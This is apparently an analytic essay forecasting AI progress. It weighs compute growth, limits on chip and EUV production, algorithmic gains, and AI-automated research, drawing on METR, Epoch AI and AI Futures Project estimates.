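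One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the leveling off is real, delays are longer still, and even the milestone for week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

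OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so the model is easy to apply to other compute forecasts. If compute grows 1.44-fold a year, the time horizon would also grow about 1.44-fold a year, doubling every 23 months instead of every seven.

Recent progress has not followed this rule closely. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised its estimates of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year. The leading labs' compute has grown only three- to fourfold a year. If the new ratio between these growth rates lasted, compute growth of 1.44-fold a year would give a doubling about every 15 months. That would still be a large slowdown, but the change in the ratio suggests that something besides compute has sped up.

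The model could easily fail to capture such a change because compute is the only input to algorithmic research in its main version. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. With human researchers included, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the team deliberately excluded the possibility that AI systems could do the research and improve algorithms ever faster on the same chips. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat and automated research to speed it up once time horizons reached tens of hours.

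### Forecasts in which AI does the research

The AI Futures Project's timelines model accounts for automated research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses time horizons, company revenue, or how much AI already speeds up coding to estimate the effective compute this milestone requires.

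Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the last method and give a simple version of it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI had doubled engineers' speed. He assumed that the gain over working without AI (the speedup minus 1) would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

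The full model includes compute, which this simple version omits. A lab has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. In August the group began simulating this training explicitly, which made very fast progress less likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also written in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow AI progress, before accounting for any help from automated research.

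| Forecast for the Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast assigns 40% of the probability to a period of two and a half years and the next 40% to the following four decades. A compute slowdown would produce a distribution like this, although the long tail must also reflect doubts about the whole method.

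By November the group expected much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. A company with this level of AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

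If they are right, these milestones will come before AI's share of chip production stops rising, and the slowdown will affect only what happens afterwards. But their record is a reason for caution. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of the speedup that changed their minds below 4%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had also expected slower progress.

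### Do algorithms matter more than compute?

The main objection to basing timelines on chips is that recent progress came mostly from better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were the most capable models in the world at release. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

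In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

A run of 10^26 operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. At 40% utilization, it takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2.4% of the compute that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. With half its chips, Anthropic could have made the run 20 times larger, so the world's supply of chips did not directly limit the size of the run for these models. Kaplan also thinks outside estimates of training compute are usually too high, which casts some doubt on Epoch's fivefold yearly growth trend.

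Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are also high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons and estimated a 3.5-fold annual gain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the two central estimates imply that algorithms account for 44% to 53% of the growth in effective compute. The proportion would be much higher for a lab whose training runs hardly grew.

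Algorithms may have improved faster still in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to reason and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. OpenAI's total compute did not start growing seven times as fast, so better algorithms or data probably explain much of the change. But OpenAI could also have put a larger part of its compute into pretraining, and the test text came from its own code, so the result may not apply as well to other text.

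If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year whatever happened to compute, effective compute would grow only about 22% more slowly in 2032 than in 2027. The end of share capture would then hardly change most timelines.

### What better algorithms cost in compute

However, researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annual rate of spending therefore grew about 90-fold, while most of its models were still trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Much of the added compute went to research. Even Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures show that the largest training run is a poor measure of a lab's need for compute, but they don't show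 that the lab could have done the same research with fewer chips.

The best evidence on whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that this was not because its training compute was growing faster. They tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to stop it from increasing over the next year.

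The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

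*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, so its speedup could be the same improvement arriving later rather than the result of coding agents. If so, it would be a one-time increase, and AI labor would have replaced much less compute than METR's report suggests.

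Even if AI caused the speedup, it took a great deal of AI labor. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, because better algorithms are only one part of effective compute. If labor and experiment compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, she thinks the present figure may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speedup, which is consistent with this, though people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

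Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's report gives AI too much credit. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labor makes software progress 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speedup to AI.

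If the end of share capture slowed growth in research compute from 2.8-fold to 1.44-fold a year, the same formula implies that labor would have to grow roughly an extra 1.7-fold every year to keep software progress on its old path. That compounds to about 14-fold over five years. Hiring could not provide this, but AI plausibly could, since coding speedups have recently grown faster than that. Even then, training compute would grow more slowly, so algorithms would have to improve faster than before to keep effective compute growing at its old rate.

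However, this calculation applies the formula well beyond the evidence for it. Labs have so far expanded labor and compute together, and nobody has shown that the same exponents hold when one grows much faster than the other. If researchers can't judge an idea without a large experiment, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that cuts compute use by 10% in a small run but by 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers miss out on such gains when runs stop growing. Davidson expects this to matter little, because labs probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another of his examples, holding training compute constant reduces a year's algorithmic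 gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. The loss after share capture ended should be smaller, because compute would still grow.

Algorithmic progress will therefore probably slow after share capture ends, but by less than compute does. The likely outcome is between the two columns in the table of yearly chances. If METR's account of Anthropic is right, it would be closer to the constant-progress column, or above it.

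### Training runs, experiments and agents

The slowdown would affect a lab's three main uses of compute differently.

| Use | Recent yearly growth | Yearly growth after share capture ends |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | About 5-fold | 1.44-fold, once the run's part of the lab's compute also stops rising |
| Research | 3- to 4-fold, if it grows with the lab's spending | 1.44-fold |
| AI agents running at once | 4.6-fold | Up to about 2.5-fold |

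The largest training run has the most room to grow. If Anthropic used half its chips for one run instead of 2.4%, it could keep the run growing fivefold a year for almost two years without new chips. It would have to give up experiments and paying customers, and a larger model usually costs more to run afterwards. Anthropic may not need a larger run, though. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher.

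Growth in the number of agents would hold up best. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as many agents. If that improvement continued while compute grew 1.44-fold a year, agent capacity would still grow about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is probably too optimistic for the long run, because much of the gain came from newer chips with more memory and faster links, and Li expects growth to slow. Further gains like these would also need more HBM, just when AI could no longer take much more DRAM capacity from other buyers.

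Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected HBM shipments to estimate how many GPUs manufacturers could build. They concluded that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Epoch AI puts the upper limit at nearly 2 billion agents if they use cheap models.

Better software also lets the same chips run more agents of a given ability. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A slowdown in chip production would therefore hardly affect a company satisfied with 2026 abilities, but would matter much more to one that always wants the newest model, because new models tend to use up the savings.

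Research has the least protection because it competes with both other uses. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A year at that rate would multiply it 4,000-fold, so it can't continue for long. Until it slows, the agents meant to make up for scarce experiment compute will take a growing share of the same chips. Outsiders could follow this if labs regularly reported how they divide their compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

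### Could AI pay for its own expansion?

If hundreds of millions of AI agents did valuable work, the economy might grow fast enough to pay for far more chip factories. Rising chip production could then replace share capture, and growth in AI compute would not slow down.

An early version of this feedback is already under way, because AI revenue helps pay for more compute. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which is still equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. Investors' optimism about future revenue also helps explain why TSMC is working on about 20 factories at once. The central case for chip output therefore already includes some of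 this feedback.

Much faster economic growth could quickly solve the funding problem. If AI added 10 percentage points to world growth in one year, the extra output would be about $12 trillion. Investing a fifth of it in AI would more than triple the roughly $1 trillion that companies now spend each year.

Once AI's share of chip production stops rising, more spending would not increase wafer output fast enough to keep compute growing at the same pace. Suppose the share stops rising in 2029, as in the middle scenario, but the compute added each year still has to grow 1.9-fold in 2030. With compute per wafer growing 1.22-fold, total output of leading-edge wafers would have to rise 56% that year instead of 18%, or about 3 million wafers more than in the central case. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, chipmakers would need just over 100 extra EUV tools, while ASML is likely to make only about 93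 in 2029. ASML's production would have to more than double, before counting the tools needed for extra memory, and wafer output would have to rise another 56% in 2031.

A factory takes two to three years to build, and ASML's suppliers need years to expand. To prevent a slowdown in 2030, chipmakers and toolmakers would have to be convinced that demand justified doubling their plans, and start by about the end of 2027. If AI's share kept rising until 2031, as in the late scenario, they would have until about the end of 2029. In the first case, they probably couldn't wait for faster growth to appear in economic statistics, so they would have to act on forecasts or AI companies' revenue.

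The AI Futures Project's November forecast nearly fits this schedule. If AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, companies would have an overwhelming reason to order more factories in 2028. Since AI can do little to shorten construction at first, those factories would start producing around 2030 or 2031, one to two years after AI's share stops rising in the middle scenario. Compute growth would still slow during that gap, but AI systems would already be doing most of the research by then.
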